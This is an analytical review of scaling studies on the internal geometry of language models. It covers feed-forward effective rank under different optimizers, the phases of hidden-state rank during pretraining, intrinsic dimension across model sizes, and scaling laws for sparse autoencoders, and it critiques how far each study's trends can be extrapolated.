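The published medians also allow a small extrapolation test. A power law fitted to the four narrowest widths mispredicts the soft rank at $8m$ by 33, 23 and 21 percent for the three models, in order of size. Doubling the value at $4m$ is slightly more accurate for two models and much more accurate for the third. For hard rank, the fits predict about 16, 45 and 41, but the measured values are 46, 53 and 80. These errors are large for a forecast that only doubles the width, so even the soft-rank trend is much less predictable than the loss.

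The widths span only an eightfold range, so other curves could fit the data equally well. Jha and Reagen explain in a later paper that estimating one exponent can require training eight models, and they agree that models with over a billion parameters would provide stronger evidence. They treat the exponents from their weaker fits as evidence of direction rather than as precise constants.

The hard-rank exponent may not be stable across their own experiments. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) varied the inner width over the same range and found that the hard rank was a nearly constant share of that width when the network normalised its activations before each attention and feed-forward step, as the 2025 models did. A constant share implies an exponent near 1 instead of 0.4 to 0.6.

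### How the optimizer changes the exponents

Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, repeated the 2025 sweep with several optimizers, which the original had not compared. They used GPT-style models trained on educational web text, and tested a 160M base model at eight inner widths, from $1m$ to $8m$, and a 350M model at four, from $1m$ to $4m$.

AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, rescales the update to each weight separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. An update matrix splits into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and usually a few are much stronger than the rest. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, so each update changes the weights equally in these directions. NorMuon also evens out the updates across neurons. Dion resembles Muon but limits each update to a fraction of the possible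 directions, here between one half and one sixteenth.

The optimizers gave very different exponents. Rare tokens here are the least frequent token types that together make up a third of the text:

| Optimizer | Soft rank, all tokens (160M / 350M) | Hard rank, all tokens (160M / 350M) | Hard rank, rare tokens (160M / 350M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.29 / 0.46 | 0.44 / 0.39 |
| Muon | 0.96 / 1.05 | 0.82 / 1.21 | 1.02 / 1.13 |
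| NorMuon | 1.01 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 1.04 / 0.88 |
| Dion, one sixteenth | 0.74 / 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.48 |

With Muon and NorMuon, the gap between the hard and soft ranks nearly disappears for rare tokens, and at 350M Muon's hard rank grows faster than its soft rank. Tail-first growth is therefore not a general property of wide feed-forward layers. Jha and Reagen accept this and now treat the exponents as depending on both the architecture and the optimizer. Muon's hard-rank exponent of 1.21 can't hold indefinitely, because the hard rank can't exceed the inner width.

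The Dion runs are the best evidence that the optimizer causes the difference, because they vary one setting gradually. As the fraction of directions in each update fell from one half to one quarter, one eighth and one sixteenth, the hard-rank exponent for rare tokens fell from 0.88 to 0.67, 0.48 and 0.40. The fits had $R^2$ of at least 0.98, so hard rank can follow a regular curve over this range under some training procedures. The soft-rank exponent fell less, from 0.95 to 0.72.

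A badly chosen learning rate doesn't explain the gap between AdamW and Muon. When Jha and Reagen tried three learning rates for each optimizer, AdamW's highest exponent for rare tokens was 0.44 and Muon's lowest was 0.80. But the exponents also varied considerably under the same optimizer. Reducing the number of attention heads from 12 to 6, at a fixed parameter count, raised the exponent for rare tokens from 0.44 to 0.75 with AdamW and from 1.02 to 1.39 with Muon.

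Each point in these fits comes from a single training run, so the fits can't show how much the exponents vary between seeds. The exponents also differ between layers. Muon's exponent of 1.02 describes the average rank across layers, whereas fitting each layer separately gives a median exponent of 0.75. The 2025 study used the median rank across layers, so its exponents aren't directly comparable to these.

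Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, using models trained with three seeds. They measured an entropy-based rank similar to the soft rank, but on the hidden states after each layer. In a 124M GPT-2 model, the average rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. In an image model, the averages were 6.9 and 1.9. They didn't vary the inner width, so their results support a difference in rank between the optimizers but not a difference in exponent.

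### Similar loss with different rank scaling

Muon and NorMuon also reached a lower loss than AdamW, so their higher ranks might simply reflect better training. To test this, Jha and Reagen trained the AdamW models for 12,000 steps instead of 6,000. This brought the AdamW models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) close to that of the models trained for 6,000 steps with the most restricted version of Dion. The perplexities were 34.25 for AdamW and 34.18 for Dion at the narrowest width, and 28.29 and 29.23 at the widest.

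The hard-rank exponents were 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion, even though the two sweeps had nearly the same perplexity at every width. Loss alone therefore does not determine how hard rank scales. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer, because the AdamW models also trained for twice as long. Ruan and colleagues show theoretically that, for a one-layer classifier on idealised data, Muon produces a higher effective rank than Adam or plain gradient descent at the same training loss.

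AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 after 6,000 steps, so the extra training nearly removed the trend. For rare tokens, the hard rank of the widest network rose to 394 after 4,000 steps, then fell to 246 by the end. The hard rank of the network half as wide fell only from 416 to 365, so it ended well above that of the widest network. Perplexity kept improving at every width. The hard-rank exponent therefore depends on when training stops. Studies that track effective rank as larger models pretrain also find reversals.

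Rank and loss can still be closely related within one architecture. *NerVE* reports a correlation of −1.00, to two decimal places, between final hard rank and perplexity across GPT-2 models with eight different inner widths. In such a family, hard rank adds almost no information once the loss is known. In the 70M LLaMA-style models, however, perplexity fell from 38.6 to 31.1 when the inner width increased from $1m$ to $6m$, while hard rank was 11 at both widths. A wider layer can therefore improve predictions without spreading its variance over more dominant directions.

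### What an untrained layer would give

None of these comparisons shows how much of the growth in rank is due to training. Neither scaling study compares its exponents with those of untrained networks, though a simple calculation suggests the comparison could matter.

Suppose the hidden states spread evenly over their $m$ directions and the first feed-forward matrix is random, with independent entries of mean zero and variance 1. Before the nonlinear function, each of the $w$ activations has a variance of about $m$, and the covariance between any two of them has a mean square of $m$. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix then sum to about $wm$, and their squares sum to about $wm^2 + w^2m$, so

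$$R_{\text{hard}} \approx \frac{(wm)^2}{wm^2 + w^2m} = \frac{wm}{w+m}.$$

For $m = 768$, the hard rank rises from 384 at $w = m$ to 683 at $w = 8m$, and cannot exceed 768. A power law still fits the eight widths with an $R^2$ of about 0.95 and an exponent of 0.27, close to the 0.29 that Jha and Reagen measured with AdamW at 160M. So an exponent of this size could arise without any training, and a curve that is levelling off can look like a power law over an eightfold range.

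The calculation is only a rough guide to the real baseline. Hidden states are less evenly spread on ordinary text because a few tokens make up much of it, and the nonlinear function also changes the spectrum. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (2026) describes how a sufficiently wide random nonlinear layer can separate every input in a dataset, even when the inputs occupy few dimensions. That result concerns ordinary matrix rank, which counts every nonzero direction equally, so it doesn't predict the hard rank. Running untrained networks on the same text and computing the same ranks would measure the real baseline and take little compute.

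The soft rank would grow faster than the hard rank even if the spectrum kept the same shape as the layer widened. Jha and Reagen report that in models such as LLaMA, the $k$-th largest eigenvalue is typically proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 1.3. If $\alpha$ stays at 1.2 and a wider layer only adds smaller eigenvalues to the same spectrum, increasing the inner width from 768 to 6,144 raises the hard rank from 13 to 16 and the soft rank from 62 to 127. In the 130M model, however, the hard rank rose from 14 to 53 and the soft rank from 135 to 1,257. Both increases are much larger than this calculation gives, so the wider trained networks also spread their variance more evenly, including among the leading directions.

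Estimation error can also distort the ranks. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the participation ratio is strongly biased in small samples and proposes a correction. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that noise spread evenly over all directions pushes the estimate up towards the full dimension. Sampling error is probably minor in the optimizer study, which computed its spectra from about 10.5 million tokens, far more than the largest inner width of 6,144.

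Results from image networks give another reason to expect the ranks to level off. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) reports that as networks become wider, the covariances of their activations become more alike across random initializations, apart from a rotation. Rotation doesn't change eigenvalues, so the spectra become more alike too. If feed-forward spectra in language models also approach a fixed limit, the hard rank will level off, and a power law will fit only part of its rise. A few small models with much wider feed-forward layers could test this. As the layer width grows from $8m$ to $32m$, a power law with an exponent of 0.27 predicts a 45 percent rise in hard rank, whereas the random-layer formula predicts 9 percent.

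## Geometry of hidden states during pretraining and across model sizes

When Jha and Reagen gave their AdamW models extra training, the hard rank of the widest feed-forward layers rose and then fell while the loss kept improving. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found similar reversals in the hidden states of two families of open models during pretraining. The reversals followed the same sequence at every model size.

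They ran saved checkpoints of each model on 15,000 passages of web text and recorded the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each passage. They then computed two measures from the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix. The first, RankMe, is another name for the soft rank used for feed-forward layers. The second, αReQ, is the exponent $\alpha$ in a power law fitted to the eigenvalues, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. A larger $\alpha$ means fewer directions hold most of the variance, so $\alpha$ usually falls when RankMe rises.

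Only $\alpha$ is directly comparable between models of different widths, because RankMe, like the soft rank of feed-forward layers, can rise with width even if the spectrum keeps the same shape. RankMe can still be compared at different points in the training of one model, because the width is fixed.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

The models were OLMo-2, with 1 and 7 billion parameters and about four trillion training tokens, and Pythia, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In each, the variance first collapsed onto a few directions during the learning-rate warm-up, the short initial period in which the optimizer's step size increases. RankMe then grew two- to threefold and later fell as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The loss decreased almost monotonically throughout. Intermediate layers went through the same phases, and the pattern did not depend on the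 number of passages, their length or the text collection.

The phases roughly coincide with changes in behaviour. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2 7B continued almost any opening sentence by repeating one phrase. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to resemble those of a lookup table that finds the longest string of recent tokens that also appears in the training data, then predicts the next token from how often each token followed that string. The resemblance peaked near the end of the expansion. It mostly reflects short-range statistics, since 89 percent of the matching strings on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, had five tokens or fewer. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mainly during the compression, while accuracy on SciQ, which has multiple-choice science questions, improved in both phases.

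Across the checkpoints of each Pythia model from 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between RankMe and SciQ accuracy was between −0.64 and −0.89. Accuracy also rose while RankMe was increasing, so the negative correlation does not mean that a lower rank improves accuracy. Li and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

To explain the sequence, they studied a much simpler classifier. A linear map turns each input into $d$ features, and a second matrix turns the features into scores for $n$ classes. Training with cross-entropy produced all three phases only when some classes were more frequent than others and $d$ was smaller than $n$. If either condition was missing, the features spread out until they reached a plateau and never contracted. Language models satisfy both conditions, with tokens as the classes and the width as $d$.

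In this model, the frequent classes separate first, and the effective rank grows as predictions for them become more confident. The rare classes separate later. By then no unused directions remain, so training encodes the rare classes along directions that are already strong. If $\sigma_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ and $\eta$ the learning rate, gradient descent changes it at the rate

$$\dot\sigma_i = -\eta\, g_i\,\sigma_i,$$

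where $g_i$ depends on how the remaining prediction errors line up with that direction. For the same $g_i$, a strong direction grows by more than a weak one. But this alone would not reduce RankMe, because if $g_i$ were equal for all directions, every strength would grow by the same percentage and the shares of variance would stay the same. Compression requires faster proportional growth in the dominant directions. That happened in the simulation, but the equation doesn't guarantee it.

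### Whether the timing follows model size

The toy model predicts a contraction at any realistic width, since even the widest Pythia model has only about a tenth as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens. The toy model doesn't predict when the contraction begins in a transformer of a given size. Li and colleagues report that the phases occur at every size, but they don't fit a formula to the timing.

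The public Pythia checkpoints would allow a direct test because all the models saw the same data in the same order. One could record the step at which RankMe peaks in each of the smaller models, fit a curve to those steps, and check its prediction against the 12-billion-parameter model. The end of the initial collapse is less suitable because it coincides with the warm-up, whose length the developer chooses. Each large model was trained only once, so nobody knows how much the peak would move with another seed.

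The number of phases is uncertain too. Li and colleagues note that OLMo-2 7B's representations may expand and contract again late in training. In the OLMo-2 1B checkpoints they used for a fine-tuning experiment, RankMe rose with further pretraining, which is hard to reconcile with compression as the last phase.

Some independent evidence suggests that the sequence recurs. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with runs that began with other data, such as formal logical derivations. RankMe followed a pattern consistent with expansion and compression, but the transition came at different times in different layers. The model that started with logic had the lowest RankMe during compression, so the degree of compression depends on the training data as well as any effect of model size. Some training choices matter less. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in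 Language Models* (2026) found that the effective rank of final-layer states varied little with hyperparameters such as batch size.

### Changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it. Li and colleagues measured RankMe through three consecutive stages of this training in one model, Tülu 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. RankMe rose throughout supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model on example responses. It also rose throughout preference training, which raised the probability of responses that people preferred relative to those they rejected. It fell throughout reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

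The fall in rank came with a narrower range of solutions. On a set of competition maths problems, the model after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning did better than its starting point when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. We would expect this if reinforcement learning concentrates the model on solutions it already favours. But no experiment changed the rank alone, so we can't conclude that the lower rank caused the loss of variety. The three stages also ran in a fixed order, so the contraction may depend on the expansion before it. And because they ran on only one model, we can't tell how any of these effects scale with size.

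### Alignment with the unembedding

RankMe and $\alpha$ measure how variance is spread across directions, but not what those directions are used for. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, May 2026) proposed a measure of whether the geometry serves prediction. It tests whether the distances between hidden states at one layer align more closely with the directions the unembedding uses than with random subspaces of the same dimension, which provide a baseline for each width.

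Xu applied the test to seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to three models from other families. In the layer where it was strongest, the alignment was 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random baseline. But Pythia models of width 1,024 or less gradually lost the alignment in their late layers during training, even as their loss improved, while models of width 2,048 or more kept it. Xu traced this to a few dominant directions that moved away from the directions the unembedding uses. Removing these dominant directions restored the alignment, so they had masked the predictive structure without destroying it.

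If this result holds, it is a clear case of an internal change that is not visible in the loss curve. However, no Pythia model has a width between 1,024 and 2,048, so we can't tell whether the change is gradual or has a sharp threshold. Width also may not be the cause, because all Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is over 4,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and only about 43 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With enough training, the wide models might also lose their alignment, and the apparent threshold would then be a difference in timing.

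*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) offers a possible reason why wider models would separate the two kinds of structure more easily. It found that the part of the hidden state used for prediction had a low effective rank that stayed roughly constant as models grew, and that the additional dimensions went to the rest of the hidden state. A narrow model has less room for this remaining variation outside the directions that the unembedding uses.

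In November 2026, Xu replaced the text of the May preprint with a paper on a different question, under the new title *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). Its abstract and list of contributions include no claim about a width threshold. The original claim remains in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference. The replacement doesn't refute the threshold, but the claim now has much weaker support than it would have from a current paper with full methods and results.

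The new paper also gives a reason to be careful with measures based on distance. Suppose a small change to the final hidden state moves the score of token $t$ by $\delta_t$, after subtracting the average over the vocabulary. The squared distance that the scores move is $D$, and the resulting change in the prediction is approximately $F$:

$$D = \sum_t \delta_t^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t p_t\left(\delta_t-\sum_s p_s\delta_s\right)^2.$$

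$D$ counts every token equally, whereas $F$ weights each token by its probability. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each, and a change moves one score up by 0.2 and the other down by 0.2. Then $D$ is 0.08 and $F$ is 0.02. If the scores of two very improbable tokens move by the same amounts instead, $D$ is still 0.08 but $F$ is close to zero.

In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu changed the hidden state along the 5 percent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of equal length but, on average, changed the prediction several times as much, though a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. Two models could therefore look nearly the same when compared by distance and still differ in directions that matter for their predictions.

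The variance of a direction can also be a poor guide to its importance for a task. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions in Pythia-1B, SciQ accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.23, about the level of guessing among four options. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 0.85. A change in the dominant directions can therefore change RankMe substantially without much effect on this task.

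### Intrinsic dimension across sizes

The covariance spectrum describes linear structure, so a long curve that winds through a hundred dimensions can have a high effective rank even though one number specifies a position on it. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers are needed to specify a position within a small neighborhood of the data.

One common estimator, TWO-NN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$. If points fill a $k$-dimensional region evenly, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power $k$, so the probability that $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $x$ is $x^{-k}$. The average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$ is then $1/k$, which gives the estimate

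$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i})}.$$

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applied this estimator and a second one, which uses more neighbours, to about 1,800 hidden states per layer from six models. Intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell. The table gives the peak values, with the smaller model of each family first:

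| Family | Parameters | Width | TWO-NN | Second estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M / 1.5B | 768 / 1,600 | 19.2 / 20.2 | 23.1 / 27.0 |
| OPT | 125M / 1.3B | 768 / 2,048 | 19.5 / 20.9 | 25.0 / 29.1 |
| Pythia | 160M / 1B | 768 / 2,048 | 21.7 / 22.1 | 27.0 / 29.8 |

Mabrok describes the peak as remarkably consistent across model sizes. The estimators alone would not produce this result. By a rough calculation, TWO-NN would estimate a dimension of about 150 for 1,800 independent Gaussian vectors of width 768, and about 250 at width 2,048. Both estimates are far below the true dimensions because the estimator is strongly biased at high dimension, but they are also far above 20 and grow with width.

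The values in the table may still not be constant. The larger model has the higher value in all three families, though this would happen by chance one time in eight. With the second estimator, the GPT-2 values correspond to a power law in width with an exponent of 0.21. This power law predicts a peak of about 38 for a GPT-2-style model of width 8,192, while a constant predicts 27. Measuring a few more widths, with several samples of text at each, could distinguish the two.

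*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) extends the range of widths to 4,096 and also reports no dependence on model size or depth. However, its estimates range from 5 to 38, so a slow increase would be easy to miss.

### Reasoning at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, a company preprint, compared two Llama models as they wrote out their reasoning on four kinds of problems. One measure is the number of principal directions needed to account for 95 percent of the variance across problems, here called the global dimension. Another is the ratio of this number to the typical dimension within a single written solution:

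| Domain | Problems | Global dimension (8B / 70B) | Ratio to dimension within a solution (8B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 / 274 | 9.82 / 0.98 |
| Maths | 7,473 | 501 / 501 | 9.82 / 9.82 |
| Science | 500 | 237 / 235 | 4.65 / 1.03 |
| Code | 164 | 115 / 92 | 1.12 / 1.10 |

Anderson concludes that scale reorganises reasoning differently in each domain: legal reasoning "crystallises" into a simpler form, while scientific and mathematical reasoning hardly change. But the global dimension comes from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. Its fall on legal problems is therefore a change in how the two models represent the problems.

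Some of the numbers may also be artefacts of the analysis. The global dimension is 501 in three cases, which is what a program might return if it kept only 500 directions and they accounted for less than 95 percent of the variance. If so, the true values are unknown, and the dimension for maths could have risen or fallen a lot even though the reported value is unchanged. Dividing the global dimension by the ratio gives the dimension within a solution, which shows a similar pattern. It is 51 in all four cases with a ratio of 9.82 or 4.65, and between about 84 and 280 in the others. A limit of 50 directions in some of the analyses would explain this. In law, most of the tenfold fall in the ratio comes from the increase in the dimension within a solution from 51 to about 280, so the fall could be largely an artefact.

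A third measure was nearly identical in every domain and at both sizes. The average cosine between successive steps of the hidden state was about −0.4, which Anderson interprets as an oscillation characteristic of transformers. But successive differences between unrelated vectors also point in partly opposite directions. If $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length $s$, then

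$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(h_1-h_0)\cdot(h_2-h_1)]}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h_1-h_0\rVert^2} = \frac{-s}{2s} = -\frac{1}{2}.$$

The middle vector is added in the first step and subtracted in the second, so most of the apparent constant could come from the definition, without any special dynamics.

Even if every measurement were sound, two sizes could not establish a trend. Any formula with two adjustable parameters passes exactly through two points, so a good fit provides no evidence for it. Taking the legal values at face value, three simple formulas give very different forecasts for the intermediate and larger sizes that Anderson suggests testing:

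| Assumed form | 33B | 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in parameter count | 338 | 168 |
| Straight line in log parameter count | 353 | 90 |
| Single step between 8B and 70B | 501 or 274 | 274 |

The effect of size also can't be separated from other differences between the models, because there is only one model of each size, and the smaller is from the Llama 3 release while the larger is from Llama 3.1. Anderson acknowledges that two sizes are too few to distinguish a sharp transition from smooth compression.

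### Forecasting from laws, phases, thresholds and constants

A smooth law would allow the most detailed forecast, predicting the value of an observable at a size nobody has trained, with an error that can be measured. None of these studies of hidden states provides a tested smooth law. Some report that a value stays constant across sizes, which would also give a numerical forecast and require less fitting. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports a particularly clear example. In small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, RankMe collapsed early in training to a floor that depended on the task but not on network size. For modular arithmetic, the floor was about 2.0 over a 210-fold range of parameter counts. This gives a precise forecast for a larger network on the same task, but the floor for a new task would have to be measured first.

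When the phases occur in the same order across models, someone who sees RankMe rising after the warm-up in a new model can expect it to fall later, but can't predict after how many tokens or by how much. If the sequence can repeat within a training run, as it may in OLMo-2 7B, they also can't conclude from a fall that the final phase has begun.

If a property appears only above or only below a certain model size, knowing that threshold makes it possible to predict which models will have the property. These predictions are reliable only well away from the threshold, and studying models on just one side of it may not reveal that it exists. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) shows this in behaviour rather than geometry. On questions that compare entities, models of four sizes first relied on how frequent the entities were and then on their positions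 in the question. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never progressed beyond this, while those with 13 and 32 billion later learned to answer correctly, after about 1 trillion and 400 billion tokens respectively.

A forecaster could have predicted the first two phases in the larger models from the two smaller ones, but not the third. The paper's controlled experiments with small GPT-2 models could have shown that a third phase was possible, because the correct method emerged there when the training data contained enough examples of the task. The paper attributes the failure at 1 and 7 billion parameters to a minimum model size. A power law fitted to the two successful models would instead put the transition at about 1.9 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model. If that model still fails well beyond 1.9 trillion tokens, either there is a real size threshold or the power law,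 which is based on only two models, is wrong.

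## Sparse autoencoders on larger models

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to identify what a language model represents, which effective rank and intrinsic dimension don't do because they measure how hidden states spread out. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that takes the activations at one layer of a finished language model and rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature, such as a particular city or a kind of programming error. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the language model's weights, unlike training concept modules together with the model.

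### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ dimensions. The encoder turns it into $n$ numbers called latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder turns the latents back into an estimate of $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. With no other constraint the task would be trivial, because two latents per dimension, one for positive values and one for negative, could copy $x$ exactly. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on active latents:

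$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. But as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out, the network could reduce this penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving a latent and doubling the length of its column. Researchers prevent this by fixing the column lengths or including them in the penalty. The penalty also makes active latents too small. If the correct value of a single latent is $v$ and its column has length 1, the loss is lowest when the latent equals $v-\lambda/2$.

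A TopK autoencoder avoids both problems. For each token, it keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero. Training minimises only the squared error.

To compare results, researchers divide the autoencoder's squared error by the squared error of always predicting the mean activation. This ratio is the share of variance that the autoencoder leaves unexplained.

### The scaling studies of 2024

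In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three autoencoders on its middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token. When compute was split optimally between latents and training steps, the autoencoders' training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute. As compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of steps.

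A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, published a more detailed law from OpenAI. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. For GPT-4, the unexplained share of variance followed

$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

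The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second is a floor that depends only on $k$. The formula gives these values:

| Number of latents | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Floor | 0.20 | 0.18 |

At $k = 32$, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many latents. The law applies only while $k$ is small compared with the width of the hidden state, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that width.

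Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 but lacked the compute to train it to convergence. They therefore could not run the obvious extrapolation test, which was to compare it with the smaller autoencoders on equal terms.

They found that the lowest error for a given amount of compute followed a power law plus a floor, except in the smallest autoencoders. But they call this comparison "arguably unprincipled", since an autoencoder with more latents has a looser bottleneck and can reach a low error more easily. When they instead trained to convergence on GPT-4 activations, the number of tokens required grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. Compute is proportional to latents times tokens, so it grows as $n^{1.65}$. At $k = 32$, the error above the floor falls only as about $C^{-0.10}$, where $C$ is compute, so halving that error would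 take over 1,000 times as much compute. The token trend can't continue forever, because the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

Gao and colleagues also trained autoencoders on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise as a null baseline. These improved with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of the same width. The larger exponent therefore reflects structure in the activations, though an untrained transformer would be a stricter baseline than noise.

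The remaining error seriously degrades the language model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. A more common metric compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activations to zero. By that metric, the same autoencoder recovers 98.2 percent of the loss, which sounds much better mainly because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much.

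### Larger autoencoders and larger language models

The joint law and the Anthropic study show how quickly enlarging the autoencoder's dictionary improves its description of one fixed representation. They can't show how the representation changes as language models grow, because both keep the language model the same.

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the model in one experiment, with $k$ fixed at 32. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and the exponent was worse, so adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

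Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found the same trend in open models. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, they trained autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on middle layers of three Qwen3 models. Explained variance fell from 0.796 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 0.743 for the 8-billion-parameter one.

| Experiment | Language model | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | Fixed | Grows from 1 to 34 million latents |
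| Gao and colleagues, joint law | Fixed | Grows, with varying $k$ |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 family | Grows | Several sizes, $k = 32$ |
| Koriagin and colleagues, main experiment | Fixed | Grows from 16,000 to 128,000 latents |
| Koriagin and colleagues, Qwen3 | Grows from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Fixed at 32,000 latents |

Larger models usually have wider hidden states, and width alone makes reconstruction harder, so an increase in error doesn't by itself show that larger models represent more features. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, the closest of $n$ random directions accounts for roughly $2\ln n/d$ of a vector's squared length. Doubling the width therefore halves the share one latent can explain, even though these vectors have no features. Repeating the noise experiment at the width of each language model would show how much of the increase in error comes from width.

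Fixing $k$ causes a related problem. If a larger model represents more features per token, 32 active latents omit more of them, however large the dictionary is. Results also depend on the choice of layer. Koriagin and colleagues found that explained variance ranged from 0.681 to 0.713 across three layers of Llama-3.1 8B. This 3-point spread within one model is not negligible beside the 5-point difference between the Qwen3 models, since that comparison uses only one layer from each model. These experiments show that larger models are harder to compress with a fixed budget of latents, but they don't show how the models' representations differ.

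### Why the curves take their shape

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as allocating latents to features. If the $i$-th most common feature is active with probability $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and a single latent can capture each feature completely, then each new latent captures the next most common feature. The error therefore falls as $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, for the same reason as the loss under weak superposition.

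Other features may take a continuous range of values and trace out a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, each latent was active on a short arc, and together the latents covered the circle. Adding latents divided the circle more finely and kept lowering the loss slightly, even with dozens of them. Latents used this way are unavailable for rarer features.

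To see when this becomes a problem, suppose that $n_i$ latents reduce the loss on feature $i$ to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The autoencoder then minimises

$$\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = n.$$

At the minimum, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal for all features. This gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

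If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the allocation of latents declines slowly with rank. The number of features found stays proportional to $n$, and the loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents at any dictionary size. The number of features found grows only as $n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a single manifold among otherwise discrete features, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a clean scaling curve doesn't show which one applies.

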